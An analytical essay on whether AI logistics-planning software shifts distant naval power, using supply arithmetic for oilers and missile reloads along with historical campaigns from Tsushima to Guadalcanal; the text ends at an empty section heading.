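# Does AI-Driven Logistics Planning Change the Balance of Distant Naval Power?

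## What a navy needs to fight far from home

Power projection is the ability to send military force far from home and keep it fighting there. Keeping it fighting is the harder part. It requires sustainment, meaning the supply, transport and repair that keep a deployed force working. A fleet an ocean away from its own ports uses up supplies every day, even when it isn't fighting. Navies meet these needs with supply ships, fuel depots and friendly harbours, and the US military is now also buying artificial intelligence to plan the deliveries. This software might change which navies can fight far from home, or it might only make existing fleets run somewhat better. The answer depends first on what a distant fleet consumes and how those supplies reach it.

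### One day of a carrier strike group

A carrier strike group is an aircraft carrier with its aircraft and the warships that protect it. Doyle (2006), in *Evaluation of Fleet Ownership versus Global Allocation of Ships*, a thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, assumed a group of one nuclear-powered carrier, one cruiser and two destroyers, with a supply ship in company. The thesis lists the Navy's peacetime planning factors, which are average daily consumption figures for each type of ship. They are twenty years old and good for orders of magnitude. Leaving out the supply ship's own needs, they add up like this:

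| Daily use | Carrier | Cruiser | Two destroyers | Group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ship fuel (barrels) | 0 | 757 | 1,292 | 2,049 |
| Jet fuel (barrels) | 3,000 | 19 | 38 | 3,057 |
| Food, spare parts and other stores (short tons) | 53 | 2 | 4 | 59 |

At 42 US gallons a barrel, the group burns about 214,000 gallons a day, three-fifths of it jet fuel. A destroyer that starts with full tanks would run out of fuel after 16 days, though no commander would let that happen. Doyle's scheduling model sets the safety level at half of a group's capacity, and a destroyer reaches half in about eight days.

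Fuel use varies a good deal between real deployments. On an earlier deployment, the carrier *Gerald R. Ford* spent 239 days under way, with 43 replenishments, 10,396 flights and 20.7 million gallons of fuel transferred, according to Janes. That works out to a replenishment every five or six days and roughly 2,060 barrels a day. On the 326-day deployment that ended in May 2026, the same ship made 23 replenishments at sea and transferred 14 million gallons, according to the U.S. Navy (2026), or about 1,020 barrels a day. Both averages are well below the planning factor of 3,000 barrels a day. They include quiet days and port visits, and the count of replenishments at sea leaves out whatever the ship loaded in harbour.

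The *Ford* took on food, fuel and ammunition in harbour at Souda Bay in Crete. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *USS Gerald R. Ford Crew Demonstrates Resilience, Readiness During Extended Deployment* (2026) also reports more than four million meals in the first eight months, or some 16,000 a day for a crew of over 4,000. The ship does not need deliveries of fresh water, since it makes more than 400,000 gallons a day from seawater.

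Spare parts, included in the table's last row, weigh little but are hard to supply because there are so many kinds. One missing component can ground an aircraft, and a carrier has no room for every component, so the navy must guess before departure which ones will fail.

Doyle's peacetime scenario includes no ammunition use, so the wartime figure has to come from elsewhere. The carrier *Harry S. Truman* and its group used more than 1.1 million pounds of ordnance during a 52-day campaign in 2025 against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, according to The Maritime Executive's *USS Truman Returns Home After Most Combat Intensive Mission in Decades*. That averages about 11 short tons a day. By Doyle's figures, a carrier's magazines hold 1,765 short tons, enough for more than five months at this pace. Use on a single day can far exceed the average, as when the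 group earlier dropped 62 short tons on targets in Somalia in one strike. When the *Truman* emptied its magazines after coming home, it still had 1,185 tonnes to hand over to two other ships, according to Naval Technology's *Mission complete*. The carrier evidently did not run short of bombs by total weight, but a ship can run short of one particular weapon while its magazines are mostly full.

Escorts use missiles unevenly, firing none on a quiet day and perhaps dozens in one heavy attack. A US destroyer has 90 or 96 vertical launch cells, and crews normally reload them in port or in sheltered water. An escort with empty cells therefore has to leave even if its fuel tanks are full. This reduces its station time, which is the days a ship spends doing its task in the area rather than travelling, loading or under repair.

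The table's first row shows zero because a nuclear carrier's reactor drives the ship. Its aircraft still burn jet fuel, so supply ships must refuel the carrier, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Navy John Lewis (TAO-205) Class Oiler Shipbuilding Program* (2025). The U.S. Navy reported that the carrier *Dwight D. Eisenhower* took on just over a million gallons of fuel and 92 pallets of cargo in one replenishment. That fuel would last nearly eight days of flying at the planning rate. Without resupply, a carrier group's destroyers could no longer move after about 16 days, and its cruiser after 20. Flying would stop around day 25, when the carrier could still steam but would have about a week's food left.

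### From the refinery to the warship

The Defense Logistics Agency, which buys supplies for all the US armed services, contracts with a refinery for the jet fuel in that table. A tanker then carries the fuel to a military fuel depot, if possible one near a forward base. A forward base is a port or airfield near the area of operations where ships can load and undergo repairs while their crews rest.

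An oiler, a naval supply ship that refuels warships at sea, collects the fuel from the depot. It can load at a pier, or it can stay at sea and load from a consolidation tanker, a chartered commercial tanker fitted to refuel oilers at sea. The US Navy calls this operation CONSOL. According to gCaptain's *U.S. Navy Increasingly Turning to Commercial Tankers for At-Sea Refueling Operations*, the practice has become crucial since the closure of Red Hill, the Navy's large fuel depot in Hawaii. One chartered tanker, the *Stena Polaris*, spent 96 days of a 145-day mission delivering diesel and jet fuel. Allies can also take part. Seapower Magazine's *USNS Earl Warren, JMSDF JS Mashū conduct CONSOL* (2026) reported a June 2026 exercise in which a US oiler linked up with a Japanese supply ship in the Philippine Sea.

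The last step is underway replenishment, the transfer of fuel, food or munitions between ships moving at sea. The two ships steam side by side on the same course while their crews pass lines and then hoses across the gap and pump the fuel through. Helicopters lift pallets over at the same time. The work is difficult, and the Congressional Research Service notes that many other navies lack the skill to do it safely and routinely.

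Supply ships can fill two roles. A station ship travels with the group and resupplies its ships, while shuttle ships run between port and the station ship. The US Navy built large, fast station ships that each carried fuel, food and ammunition, but in 2006 it had only four of them. Doyle describes the substitute, an oiler paired with a dry cargo and ammunition ship.

The oiler *Kanawha* and the supply ship *William McLean* supplied the *Ford*'s group in Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran in 2026. The U.S. Department of War's *Fueling the Fight* reports that the *Kanawha* delivered more than 17 million gallons and 3,000 pallets over 204 days, in 113 replenishments of 29 ships. The *William McLean* made 70 replenishments and moved 1,900 pallets. Seapower Magazine's *USNS William McLean Receives Presidential Unit Citation for Historic Deployment* (2026) credits the ship with "port-independent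 operations", since the warships never had to leave station for supplies. But the *William McLean* made 18 port visits in Greece and Italy. The article describes these as goodwill calls, but a supply ship has to fill its holds somewhere, so replenishment at sea shifts the need for a harbour from the warship to the supply ship.

A navy also needs people to crew its supply ships, and it cannot count on them to volunteer for every extended deployment. The *Kanawha* sailed with 92 civilian mariners, and many of them put off their scheduled relief when the war extended the deployment, according to its former chief mate in Seapower Magazine's *USNS Kanawha Receives Presidential Unit Citation Award for Combat Logistics Force Support* (2026).

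At any moment, one link in this chain limits what the whole chain can deliver. Engineers and economists call this link the binding constraint, and adding more of anything else does not help. If every oiler is away, for example, a destroyer cannot get fuel from even a full depot. If the depot burns, the constraint shifts to the fuel itself, and a spare oiler makes no difference.

### What the software plans

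AI-driven logistics planning is the use of optimisation, machine-learned forecasts or language models to decide what supplies go where, when and on which ship or aircraft. Navies used optimisation, a mathematical search for the best schedule within set limits, for decades before it was called AI. In Doyle's thesis, for example, a model assigned supply ships to 13 groups of warships over 181 days and penalised any schedule that let stocks fall below the safety level. The thesis compared the existing rule, under which each regional fleet kept its own supply ships, with one that let any supply ship serve any group. Sharing gave consistently higher minimum stocks with the same ships. Much of that gain came from the change of rule, which admirals could have made without a computer. The software measured the benefit and produced a schedule that used the new rule. However, the model's inputs included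 every group's position in advance, which no wartime planner has.

Forecasting supplies the numbers that an optimiser needs. The Defense Logistics Agency's *Transforming Defense Logistics Planning* explains that the agency is turning to machine learning to predict demand. NCMS's *Transition and Enhance Artificial Intelligence Machine Learning to Improve Supply Chain Management* announces a project that addresses the spare-parts guess described above. It aims to choose a better mix of aircraft parts for the packages that ships take to sea.

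A language model can condense several hundred supply reports into a page, or let a planner ask in ordinary words which ships would fall below half their fuel if a given port closed. Its answers are only as accurate as the stock records behind them, and planners still need the optimiser to work out a new schedule.

The Joint Sustainment Decision Tool is the Pentagon's main current effort to predict supply problems instead of reacting to them. Defense Daily's *DIU, DoD Partners Make Awards For Proactive Logistics Decision Support Tools* names Air Space Intelligence and Watchtower Labs as the winners of contracts for it. Several large parts of the department are testing prototypes until March 2027, according to Federal News Network's *DoD building AI tools to predict, mitigate risks to sustainment supply chain* (2026).

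Uncrewed supply ships are separate from AI planning software, although speeches often mention both. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon looks to AI, other tech to help tackle contested logistics challenges* (2026) reports that Robert Mantz, the Pentagon official responsible for contested logistics technology, divides the field into planning tools, "the actual movers" and ways to need fewer supplies, such as printing parts near the front. An uncrewed ship may use AI to steer, but it contributes to supply by adding cargo space, whereas planning software has to get more out of the ships that already exist.

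### How planning could shift the balance

The balance of distant naval power is how much force one navy can keep fighting far from home compared with another. Suppose one navy can sustain four groups of warships at a distance and its rival can sustain two. If software lets each sustain a tenth more, the figures become 4.4 and 2.2, and the balance stays at two to one. It would shift if one side gained more, or gained years earlier. It could also shift between a distant fleet and a defender fighting off its own coast, because the defender has short supply lines and less to gain from software that helps plan long ones.

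Better planning could help a navy most directly by getting more out of the ships it already has. An oiler that waits two days for the ship it is meant to refuel, or sails half empty, wastes capacity that a better schedule recovers.

AI could also reduce breakdowns. Predictive maintenance uses sensor and repair data to forecast failures and schedule repairs accordingly. It aims to raise operational availability, the share of time a ship or aircraft is fit for its task. With ten oilers, a rise in availability from 60 to 70 per cent puts one more at sea on an average day. This is attractive for ageing ships. The US Navy's older class of oilers has an expected life of 35 years, which the first of them reached in 2021.

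The remaining possibility is that AI could help a navy recover faster when its supply is disrupted. In contested logistics, which is supply under enemy attack or disruption, an enemy may strike a depot, sink a tanker or close a whole hub, as happened to the US Navy in Bahrain in 2026. Planners must then reassign every ship that was to load there, and software might do in minutes what takes a staff days. Quarderer (2026), a former naval attaché who works for the defence contractor Leidos, sees promise in predictive tools for the Pacific but puts more emphasis on back-up routes and allied support. That seems right, because a fast new plan only helps if there is another port to send the ships to.

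The main doubt about all three effects is that ships, bases and munitions limit distant naval power, and software produces none of them. Heritage Foundation's *U.S. Underway Replenishment Ship Capabilities and Constraints*, a think-tank estimate, puts the most fuel that US supply ships could deliver at sea in the Western Pacific at 265,000 to 280,000 barrels a day. At Doyle's peacetime rates, this would supply more than fifty carrier strike groups, many times what the US Navy has, so the estimate is best treated as an upper limit, and probably a generous one. Heritage expects deliveries to fall quickly under sustained Chinese attack without forward depots or escorts. A companion paper, Heritage Foundation's *Logistics and Survivability of U.S. Navy Replenishment Tankers in a Taiwan Conflict* (2026), estimates that losing two or three oilers would cut deliveries by 50,000 to 80,000 barrels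 a day, or about 25,000 per ship. If better planning raised deliveries by a tenth, a figure assumed only to show scale, it would add about as much fuel as one oiler delivers.

The newest American oilers cost more than $900 million each, and the first, which the Navy ordered in the 2016 budget year, arrived in July 2022. Software that did the work of an extra oiler within a year would be a bargain. But it can help only if current schedules leave ships waiting or half full. If the oilers already work to their limit, or if the shortage is of missiles that factories have not yet built, a better plan can change who gets supplies first but can't increase the total.

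## Calculating how many supply ships a distant fleet needs

A planner can work out on one sheet of paper how many oilers a fleet needs, and the same sum shows how much a better schedule could save. It starts from the oiler's round trip, including any wait for a berth or for the warships. The length of the whole trip in days is the cycle time, T:

T = days sailing out and back + days loading + days transferring + days waiting

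Over one cycle the fleet burns its daily demand multiplied by T. Dividing that by what one ship carries gives n, the number of ships that must be somewhere in the cycle at all times:

n = daily demand × T ÷ cargo per ship

Some ships will always be under repair, so a navy has to own more than n ships. The number it must own is n divided by operational availability.

### A worked example

This example uses round numbers for illustration. A fleet burns 15,000 barrels of fuel a day, about what three carrier strike groups use at the US Navy's peacetime planning rates. Each oiler carries 150,000 barrels and sails at 15 knots, or 360 nautical miles a day. Loading, transfer and waiting take eight days in total.

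If the base is 300 nautical miles away, the oiler spends 1.7 days sailing, the cycle lasts 9.7 days and n is 0.97, so one oiler is just enough. If the base is 2,200 miles away, sailing takes 12.2 days, the cycle lasts 20.2 days and n is 2.02. That is roughly the distance to the Gulf of Oman from Diego Garcia, the Indian Ocean island base that the US Navy used in 2026. At 60 per cent availability, the navy would have to own 1.6 oilers for the near base and 3.4 for the far one, which round up to two and four ships.

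The table changes one input at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Ships in the cycle, base 300 miles away | Ships in the cycle, base 2,200 miles away |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 2.02 |
| Two days less waiting | 0.77 | 1.82 |
| 20 knots instead of 15 | 0.93 | 1.72 |
| 162,000 barrels of cargo instead of 150,000 | 0.90 | 1.87 |
| Oilers leave half full | 1.93 | 4.04 |
| Demand rises by a tenth | 1.06 | 2.22 |

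Planning software might, for example, cut waiting time by two days. At the longer distance, that would reduce the number of ships needed by 10 per cent, while moving to the nearer base would halve it. With these inputs, cutting one day of waiting saves as many ships as moving the base 180 miles closer, so cutting two days is equivalent to moving it 360 miles closer. Software could not cut waiting time enough to match the nearer base, which is 1,900 miles closer.

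A 10 per cent saving also doesn't always free a ship. At 60 per cent availability, the saving cuts the example navy's requirement from 3.37 oilers to 3.04, so a planner who rounds up would still ask for four. For a fleet ten times the size, the requirement falls from 34 oilers to 31. Small percentage savings help a navy with many supply ships more, because the fractions add up to whole ships.

### What real ships carry, and how fast

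The cargo and speed in the example are close to those of real oilers. The newest American class carries 162,000 barrels at up to 20 knots, according to gCaptain's *NASSCO Secures $856 Million for Another Navy Fleet Oiler*. Using those two figures in the formula reduces the number of ships the far base needs in the cycle from 2.02 to 1.59.

The eight days of loading, transfer and waiting are much less certain. Morse's 2008 thesis at the US Naval Postgraduate School, *Optimization of Combat Logistics Force Required to Support Major Combat Operations*, allows an oiler two days in port. The oiler is an older type that sails at 16 knots and carries 72,000 barrels of ship fuel and 108,520 of jet fuel. If those two days were the only time it spent not sailing, 1.12 such ships would cover the far base. More than half of the drop from 2.02 comes from cutting the eight days to two. A planner could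 therefore recover a lot of time if a navy's oilers really lose eight days a trip, but almost none if the navy already turns them round in two.

The formula can also test other estimates. The Heritage Foundation's figures for the Western Pacific imply that each oiler delivers about 25,000 barrels a day. To match that rate, one of Morse's oilers would have to deliver a full load every 7.2 days. With two days in port, it could do so only if it loaded within about 1,000 miles of the fleet. From 2,200 miles it would deliver about 13,400 barrels a day, so Heritage's estimate depends heavily on having ports nearby.

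Consolidation tankers can shorten an oiler's trip without a new port. Suppose a chartered tanker with 300,000 barrels sails most of the way and meets the oilers 300 miles from the fleet. The example then needs 0.97 oilers and 0.93 tankers, so one commercial ship has replaced one scarce oiler. gCaptain reports that each of these transfers takes seven to eight hours. It counts 17 of them during RIMPAC 2024, a multinational exercise in the Pacific, totalling just over two million gallons. That averages about 2,800 barrels a transfer, less than 2 per cent of an oiler's load. The crews showed that they could connect the ships, but they didn't fill an empty oiler each time.

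### Why the answer usually comes out too low

The most common mistake is to use average demand. Morse criticises the spreadsheets planners used at the time for relying on averages and missing surges. In the thesis, a strike group burns 8,559 barrels of ship fuel a day while hurrying to the battle area and 4,615 once it is fighting there. A single destroyer's daily use falls from 1,200 barrels to 646. With an accompanying oiler, the group has enough ship fuel for 26 days at the lower rate but only 14 at the higher one. It therefore needs the most fuel per day on the way, before regular resupply begins.

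A destroyer can run short of fuel between deliveries even when they roughly match its consumption over the month. With two oilers working from the far base, one arrives about every ten days, but a destroyer falls to half its fuel, the usual safety level, after eight days. Unless a station ship refuels it in between, it will spend two days in every ten below that level.

Wartime demand can also exceed the figures in the planning tables. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, fuel consumption in the Pacific campaign exceeded prewar estimates, and Admiral Halsey's 111 ships burned 1,599,000 barrels of fuel in two weeks of January 1945. That is about 114,000 barrels a day. Supplying it from 2,200 miles away would require more than 15 of the example's oilers in the cycle.

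Demand at sea also rises when harbours close. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, reported in 2017 that about 30 per cent of the Navy's refuellings over the previous three years had taken place in port. Assuming each refuelling is the same size, a fleet that lost access to ports would need its supply ships to deliver 43 per cent more fuel. In the example, n at the far base would rise from 2.02 to 2.89.

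The example also assumes that every oiler arrives full and leaves empty. The *Kanawha* delivered 17 million gallons over 204 days, or about 2,000 barrels a day, which amounts to two to three full loads in nearly seven months. The example's oiler delivers 7,400 barrels a day even from the far base. The *Kanawha* was still doing its job, because an oiler that stays near the fleet and tops up warships every couple of days also serves as a reserve. A scheduler who treated all of its unused capacity as waste would remove the margin for a surge.

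An oiler carries both ship fuel and jet fuel, and one can run out before the other, so a planner who counts only total barrels can miss a shortage. When Morse's model used four oilers, the warships had acceptable levels of ship fuel, but jet fuel for the amphibious groups stayed dangerously low. Morse suggested that changing the mix of fuels the oilers carried might help more.

The last common error is to count ships that cannot sail. CNA, a research organisation that advises the US Navy, sized the supply fleet using timelines that included assumptions about maintenance and transit between theatres. Timelines are better than a single availability figure because repairs can coincide. A fleet that averages 60 per cent availability may have half its oilers in the yard when war starts.

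A ship in good repair still needs a crew. The newest American oilers each need 125 to 129 civilian mariners, according to the U.S. Navy. Breaking Defense reported that Military Sealift Command, which runs the Navy's supply ships, expected to put up to 17 ships into extended maintenance or out of service by the end of 2026 because it was critically short of mariners. That was roughly one in eight of the about 140 ships of various kinds it operated. A navy with ten oilers, seven of them fit for sea, can sail only six if it has crews for six.

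### Losing one ship

The same arithmetic shows the effect of losing an oiler to sinking or damage. From the far base, each oiler delivers about 7,400 barrels a day, so two deliver within 1 per cent of the 15,000 that the fleet burns. If the fleet loses one, deliveries fall by half and the surviving oiler arrives every 20 days, but a destroyer's full tanks last only 16 days. The commander would have to find another source of fuel, reduce movement and flying, or send some warships away.

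A single oiler from the near base delivers 15,500 barrels a day, which is enough to meet the fleet's demand. A navy with two oilers there can therefore lose one and still keep the fleet supplied.

Replanning after the loss helps only a little at the longer distance. If the staff cut two days of waiting from the surviving oiler's cycle, its deliveries would rise from 7,400 barrels a day to 8,200, replacing 11 per cent of what the fleet lost. A second oiler from another region would help far more, if the navy has one to spare and it can arrive before the fleet runs low on fuel.

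### Finding the binding constraint

A planner can find the binding constraint by adding a little of one resource, holding everything else fixed and recalculating deliveries. If deliveries go up, that resource is a binding constraint. In linear optimisation models, software calculates this gain, which economists call the shadow price, for every resource at once.

In the far base example, four oilers at 60 per cent availability put an average of 2.4 in the cycle. Suppose the fleet now needs 25,000 barrels a day and the depot can issue 20,000. The oilers can deliver only 17,800, so they are the binding constraint, and more fuel at the depot would not increase deliveries. Cutting waiting time by two days, perhaps by sending oilers to a free berth instead of a crowded port, raises deliveries to 19,800, so better planning gets the fleet more fuel. Cutting a third day would let the oilers carry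 20,900, but the depot can issue only 20,000, so further improvements to the schedule would not increase deliveries.

In Morse's main experiment, the constraint on supply changes. The thesis uses an optimisation model to schedule supply for 47 ships, in eight groups, during an invented 60-day campaign near the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea. The first run had five supply ships, only one of them an oiler. The available ports were Singapore, 800 miles from the fleet, and Okinawa, 1,000 miles away, which gave round trips of about seven and eight days. The oiler served one group per trip, so at eight days a trip it would reach each group every 64 days, but the group described above would run out of fuel in 26 days.

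Morse then added two closer ports, Subic Bay in the Philippines and Muara in Brunei. Round trips fell to four days or less, and the oiler could reach each group every 32 days, which was twice as often as before but still not often enough. Distance to port had been a serious limit, but even with the nearer ports open the fleet needed more oilers. Morse raised the number of oilers to four and replaced the other supply ships with a newer type that can carry both stores and ammunition.

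The next change was in planning. The groups had six station ships of their own and were also served by eight shuttle ships, for a total of 14. Removing all six station ships hardly changed the groups' stock levels. Morse then brought back two of the large, fast ones as shuttles for every group. Stocks of ship fuel, jet fuel, stores and ammunition all improved, with ten supply ships instead of 14.

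This gain is much larger than the 10 per cent in the worked example, but it depended on favourable conditions. Morse points out that the two nearby ports made it possible, since the groups no longer needed large stocks of their own to last between visits. The scenario also assumed that no ship broke down or sank. A commander who expected attacks on the ports might prefer to keep the station ships, even though this would require four more vessels.

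### Missiles

For most missiles, a warship has to sail to port instead of being resupplied at sea. A US destroyer fires them from vertical launch cells, which are upright tubes set into the deck. Eckstein (2023), in *US Navy prioritizes ‘game-changing’ rearming capability for ships*, explains that a crane has to hold each missile canister vertical and lower it slowly into the cell with the explosives inside. In a swell, the ship and the hanging canister move separately, so crews normally reload in port. Naval News' *U.S. Navy Holds First TRAM At-Sea VLS Loading Test* puts the time at up to half an hour per cell, so reloading a destroyer with 96 cells could take 48 hours of nonstop crane work.

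A version of the cycle formula applies to the warship itself:

warships needed to keep one on station = (days on station + days sailing + days reloading) ÷ days on station

Suppose a destroyer empties its missile cells in 30 days, sails at 15 knots and needs four days in port. If the reloading port is 300 miles away, the navy needs 1.2 destroyers to keep one on station. If the port is 2,200 miles away, it needs 1.5. If heavier fighting empties the cells in ten days, the figures become 1.6 and 2.6. The longer distance therefore requires more additional destroyers when they fire faster.

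One remedy is to reload at ports closer to the fight, which shortens the warship's trip but does not eliminate it. US destroyers reloaded in two Australian ports, Eden in 2023 and Darwin in 2024, according to the US Navy. At Eden, the *Rafael Peralta* took on an SM-2, an air-defence missile.

Reloading at sea would remove most of the trip, and the US Navy has been testing it. In October 2024, sailors on the cruiser *Chosin* used a hydraulic device called TRAM to load an empty canister into a launch cell while the ship was under way in open ocean (McMahon 2024, *Navy Demonstrates First At-sea Reloading of Vertical Launching System*). At the time, the Navy hoped to have the device in service by 2026 or 2027.

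In the summer of 2025, the crane ship *Gopher State* reloaded the destroyer *Farragut* off Norfolk, Virginia. Cargo handlers worked on the forward and rear missile cells at the same time. They used a two-canister frame at the rear, which could make the job much faster, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Tests At-Sea VLS Reloading During Command Drills* (2025). But the ships were at anchor, according to DVIDS, the US military's media service. A navy could use this method in a quiet bay near the fighting, but it would still have to protect both ships during the reload.

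By June 2026 American warships were still going back to port to reload. In its draft of the annual defence bill, the House Armed Services Committee asked the Navy for a briefing on its plans and noted "uncertainty regarding the availability" of reloading at sea, according to Naval News' *U.S. Congress Wants to Review At-Sea VLS Reloading Plans*. The committee also wanted nearer-term options using existing ships and facilities. The Navy plans more tests, so its earlier target of 2026 or 2027 for reloading at sea looks optimistic.

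Even if reloading at sea worked perfectly, the supply ship would need missiles to deliver. The time until a stock runs out depends on how fast the fleet fires and how fast the factories produce:

days until the stock is empty = missiles in stock ÷ (missiles fired per day − missiles produced per day)

A stock of 1,000 missiles lasts about 56 days if 20 are fired and two produced each day, because the stock is divided by the net loss of 18 a day. Distance, speed and waiting time aren't part of that calculation, so no choice of route can make the stock last longer.

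American purchases in 2026 suggest that stocks are a real limit. In October, the Navy awarded Raytheon $24.4 billion for SM-6 interceptors as the Pentagon tried to refill stocks depleted by conflicts in the Middle East (Stone, 2026, *US Navy awards RTX’s Raytheon $24.4B for SM-6 missiles amid stockpile concerns*). Two months earlier, the Pentagon had signed seven-year agreements with Boeing and Raytheon's parent company, RTX, to expand production of components for the SM-3, which ships use against ballistic missiles (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with Boeing, RTX to boost production of SM-3 components*). The length of those agreements suggests that production grows slowly.

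The Navy asked for 785 Tomahawks, cruise missiles that ships fire at targets on land, in its 2027 budget. That is 730 more than in 2026, according to Naval News' *U.S. Navy Requests Major Strike Weapons Package in Budget Request* (2026), so the 2026 budget paid for 55, or about one a week. The 785 missiles would fill the launch cells of eight destroyers once.

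## Checking the claim against past campaigns

Eight naval and sealift operations between 1904 and 1991 offer a rough test of whether better planning extends a navy's reach. For each one, we can imagine a staff that knows where every ship and crate is and schedules every trip without error, but has only the ships, ports and stocks that existed at the time. If this staff could have avoided a shortage, the cause was a failure of information or scheduling; otherwise, the navy lacked something physical or a government had closed a port.

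The last column of the table gives a judgement for each case. Distances are approximate and in nautical miles.

| Operation | Distance | What ran short | What a perfect plan could have removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian fleet to Tsushima, 1904–05 | 18,000 (whole voyage) | Ports where the fleet could load coal | Almost nothing |
| US fleet's world cruise, 1907–09 | 43,000 (whole voyage) | American coal ships | Some late deliveries |
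| Guadalcanal, 1942–43 | 6,600 from San Francisco | Cargo ships, piers, cargo records | Much of the delay in port |
| US advance to Okinawa, 1944–45 | 4,000 from Pearl Harbor | Supply and repair ships near the front | Little |
| Japan's oil imports, 1943–45 | 3,000 from Singapore | Tankers | Very little |
| British Pacific Fleet, 1945 | 4,000 from Sydney | Tankers and refuelling gear | Little |
| Falklands, 1982 | 7,000 from Britain | Transport ships, then helicopters | Badly loaded stores, some of the risk to the helicopters |
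| Gulf War, 1990–91 | 8,700 from the US east coast | Knowledge of what containers held | Most of the confusion over cargo |

### Coal from other countries' ships

In October 1904 Russia sent its Baltic Fleet to fight Japan on the other side of the world. The fleet burned roughly 3,000 tons of coal a day under way, and Russia had no base along the route, so it hired the Hamburg-America Line (Hapag), a German shipping company, to bring the coal. According to Hamann's study of the contracts, *Die Kohleversorgung russischer Seestreitkräfte auf ihrem Wege nach Ostasien durch die Hapag-Reederei*, Hapag had as many as eighty steamers at work at once. Deliveries ran on schedule as far as Madagascar, which the main force reached in December.

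The fleet had far more trouble finding places to load. Semenoff, an officer aboard the flagship, describes the stop at Dakar in French West Africa in *Coaling at Sea, 1905*. Japan, with British support, had protested against warring fleets coaling in neutral ports, and as soon as the Russians anchored, the French port captain asked them to leave. Paris eventually gave them 24 hours. Further down the west coast of Africa, the Russians felt sure of only one anchorage, in a German colony.

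The admiral therefore ordered the newest battleships to take 2,200 tons of coal each, twice their normal load, and the crews stacked it on the main deck. Technical experts had already warned that these ships sat too low in the water to be safe. An optimiser given the same list of closed ports would probably have recommended the same overloading, unless someone had set a limit on the risk of capsizing.

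The contract broke down in January 1905, after Japan captured Port Arthur, the Russian base in China that the fleet had set out to reinforce. Coal ships east of Madagascar now faced a greater risk of Japanese attack, so Albert Ballin, who ran Hapag, stopped deliveries and insisted that Russia buy the steamers. The two sides signed a new contract on 21 February, and the fleet left Madagascar in mid-March. It had also been waiting for reinforcements, so the coal dispute explains only part of the delay. Better planning could not have made a private company accept the risk of losing its ships.

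The fleet completed the voyage. The U.S. Naval Institute calls it "a remarkable feat" and notes that no ship was lost on the way. Japan then destroyed the fleet at Tsushima on 27 and 28 May. The Japan Times' *Horror on the high seas* (2004) credits Japan's better-trained gunners and newer, faster ships, while War on the Rocks traces the defeat to the troubled voyage. The two explanations are compatible. The Russians had almost no ammunition for practice, according to *Tsushima Straits and Mikasa*. They also averaged only about 80 miles a day over 220 days, which gave the Japanese time to repair ships and train. Supply problems weakened the fleet, but it had enough coal to reach the battle.

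Three years later the United States sent 16 battleships and 14,000 sailors around the world in peacetime (Naval History and Heritage Command, *The Great White Fleet*). The US Navy owned only 15 colliers, or coal ships, some of which could not cross an ocean. *Contested Logistics* (Luebke, Francis and Haley, 2023), a history of US naval supply, describes how the Navy chartered foreign ships to make up the difference. A late collier in Chile forced diplomats to find coal elsewhere. At Auckland, New Zealand, the fleet found only half the coal it had ordered, but enough colliers arrived in time for it to leave on schedule.

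Better tracking would have given the Navy earlier warning of those delays, and the Navy might have sent a spare ship if it had owned one. But tracking could not have removed the dependence on Britain, whose merchant ships carried most of the coal. Kent Hewitt, a junior officer on the voyage and later an admiral, concluded that in a war where Britain stayed neutral, the fleet "would have been practically immobile". After the cruise, the US Navy built large colliers of its own. *The Great White Fleet Sails Today?* (McMahon, 2018) applies Hewitt's warning to the present US Navy.

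### The queue at Nouméa

The best wartime evidence for the value of planning comes from the harbour at Nouméa, in New Caledonia. In August 1942 the United States landed a Marine division on Guadalcanal, in the Solomon Islands, to stop Japan from completing an airfield there. The transports left after three days with half the Marines' supplies still aboard. Everything sent afterwards had to travel thousands of miles by sea, and much of it went through Nouméa, about 1,000 miles short of Guadalcanal.

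Nouméa had few piers, cranes, warehouses or dock workers, and the Army and Navy competed for them. By mid-November, 37 ships were anchored there with 88,000 tons of cargo waiting to be unloaded, according to *Chaos, Confusion, and Cornflakes* (Wetselaar, 2025). Admiral William Halsey, the new commander in the South Pacific, put the whole port under one Army general. Six weeks later, Halsey reported that unloading had risen from 1,500 tons a day to nearly 10,000. That increase would have cut the time needed to clear the waiting cargo alone from 59 days to nine.

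Halsey was describing his own command's success to a superior, and progress appears to have been slower than he reported. Wetselaar also reports that the port unloaded two ships a day in its first month under the Army, while 52 more arrived. That would have cut the queue only from 37 ships to about 29. The congestion lasted until April 1943.

The change of command was only one cause of the improvement. The general also received a trained port company, Navy dock workers, experienced New Zealanders and combat troops who were waiting for orders, and Halsey had negotiated the use of a French nickel company's piers. These changes all came within a few weeks, so nobody can separate the effect of better organisation from that of more workers and more pier space. Even if organisation accounted for only a quarter of the rise that Halsey reported, it would have more than doubled the original rate,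 a far larger gain than the tenth assumed in the earlier examples.

Other delays in the campaign were planning failures with little or no physical cause. The Navy's first main supply base was at Auckland, which it considered safe from attack. Dyer's *Logistics* (1973), a chapter in a biography of Admiral Richmond Kelly Turner, who commanded the landing force's ships, describes how cargo sailed from San Francisco to New Zealand, past the islands that needed it, and then back north 1,000 miles or more. Going to Nouméa by way of Auckland added about four days of sailing, plus the time to unload, sort and reload. Halsey moved the main base to Nouméa soon after taking over. A planner could have found this improvement with a map, and some had been arguing for it since September.

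The staff also lacked basic information about their cargo. When the transports returned from the landing, the officers who had loaded them were still on Guadalcanal with the cargo lists. Turner's staff had to search every hold to find out what was left, as Luebke and colleagues describe. Turner ordered supplies from San Francisco by guesswork because requests from the island came late or not at all. One was written in pencil, without quantities or catalogue numbers. Other units also took equipment bound for Guadalcanal at bases along the way. Reliable stock records and a working radio link would have prevented much of this without extra ships.

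Extra ships were still the larger need. By November Turner had lost the use of 12 of the 27 transports and cargo ships assigned to the force, as five had been sunk and seven were under repair. The high command then proposed taking five of the remaining 15 to support operations in North Africa. Turner answered, "More, not fewer, cargo vessels are required." Even perfect records, which could have put the right crates on those 15 ships, could not have made up for the loss of the other 12. *Building Up in the South Pacific*, another account of the supply effort, stresses the need to charter, buy and build more ships.

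The United States won at Guadalcanal despite having the longer supply line, because it could protect the last few miles of it. By Dyer's account, the American supply run was about 50 per cent longer than the Japanese one. But American aircraft on the captured airfield made it dangerous for slow Japanese transports to approach by day, so Japan used fast destroyers at night instead, and these carried too little. Japan's troops starved, and it evacuated the survivors in February 1943.

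### Building a base that could move

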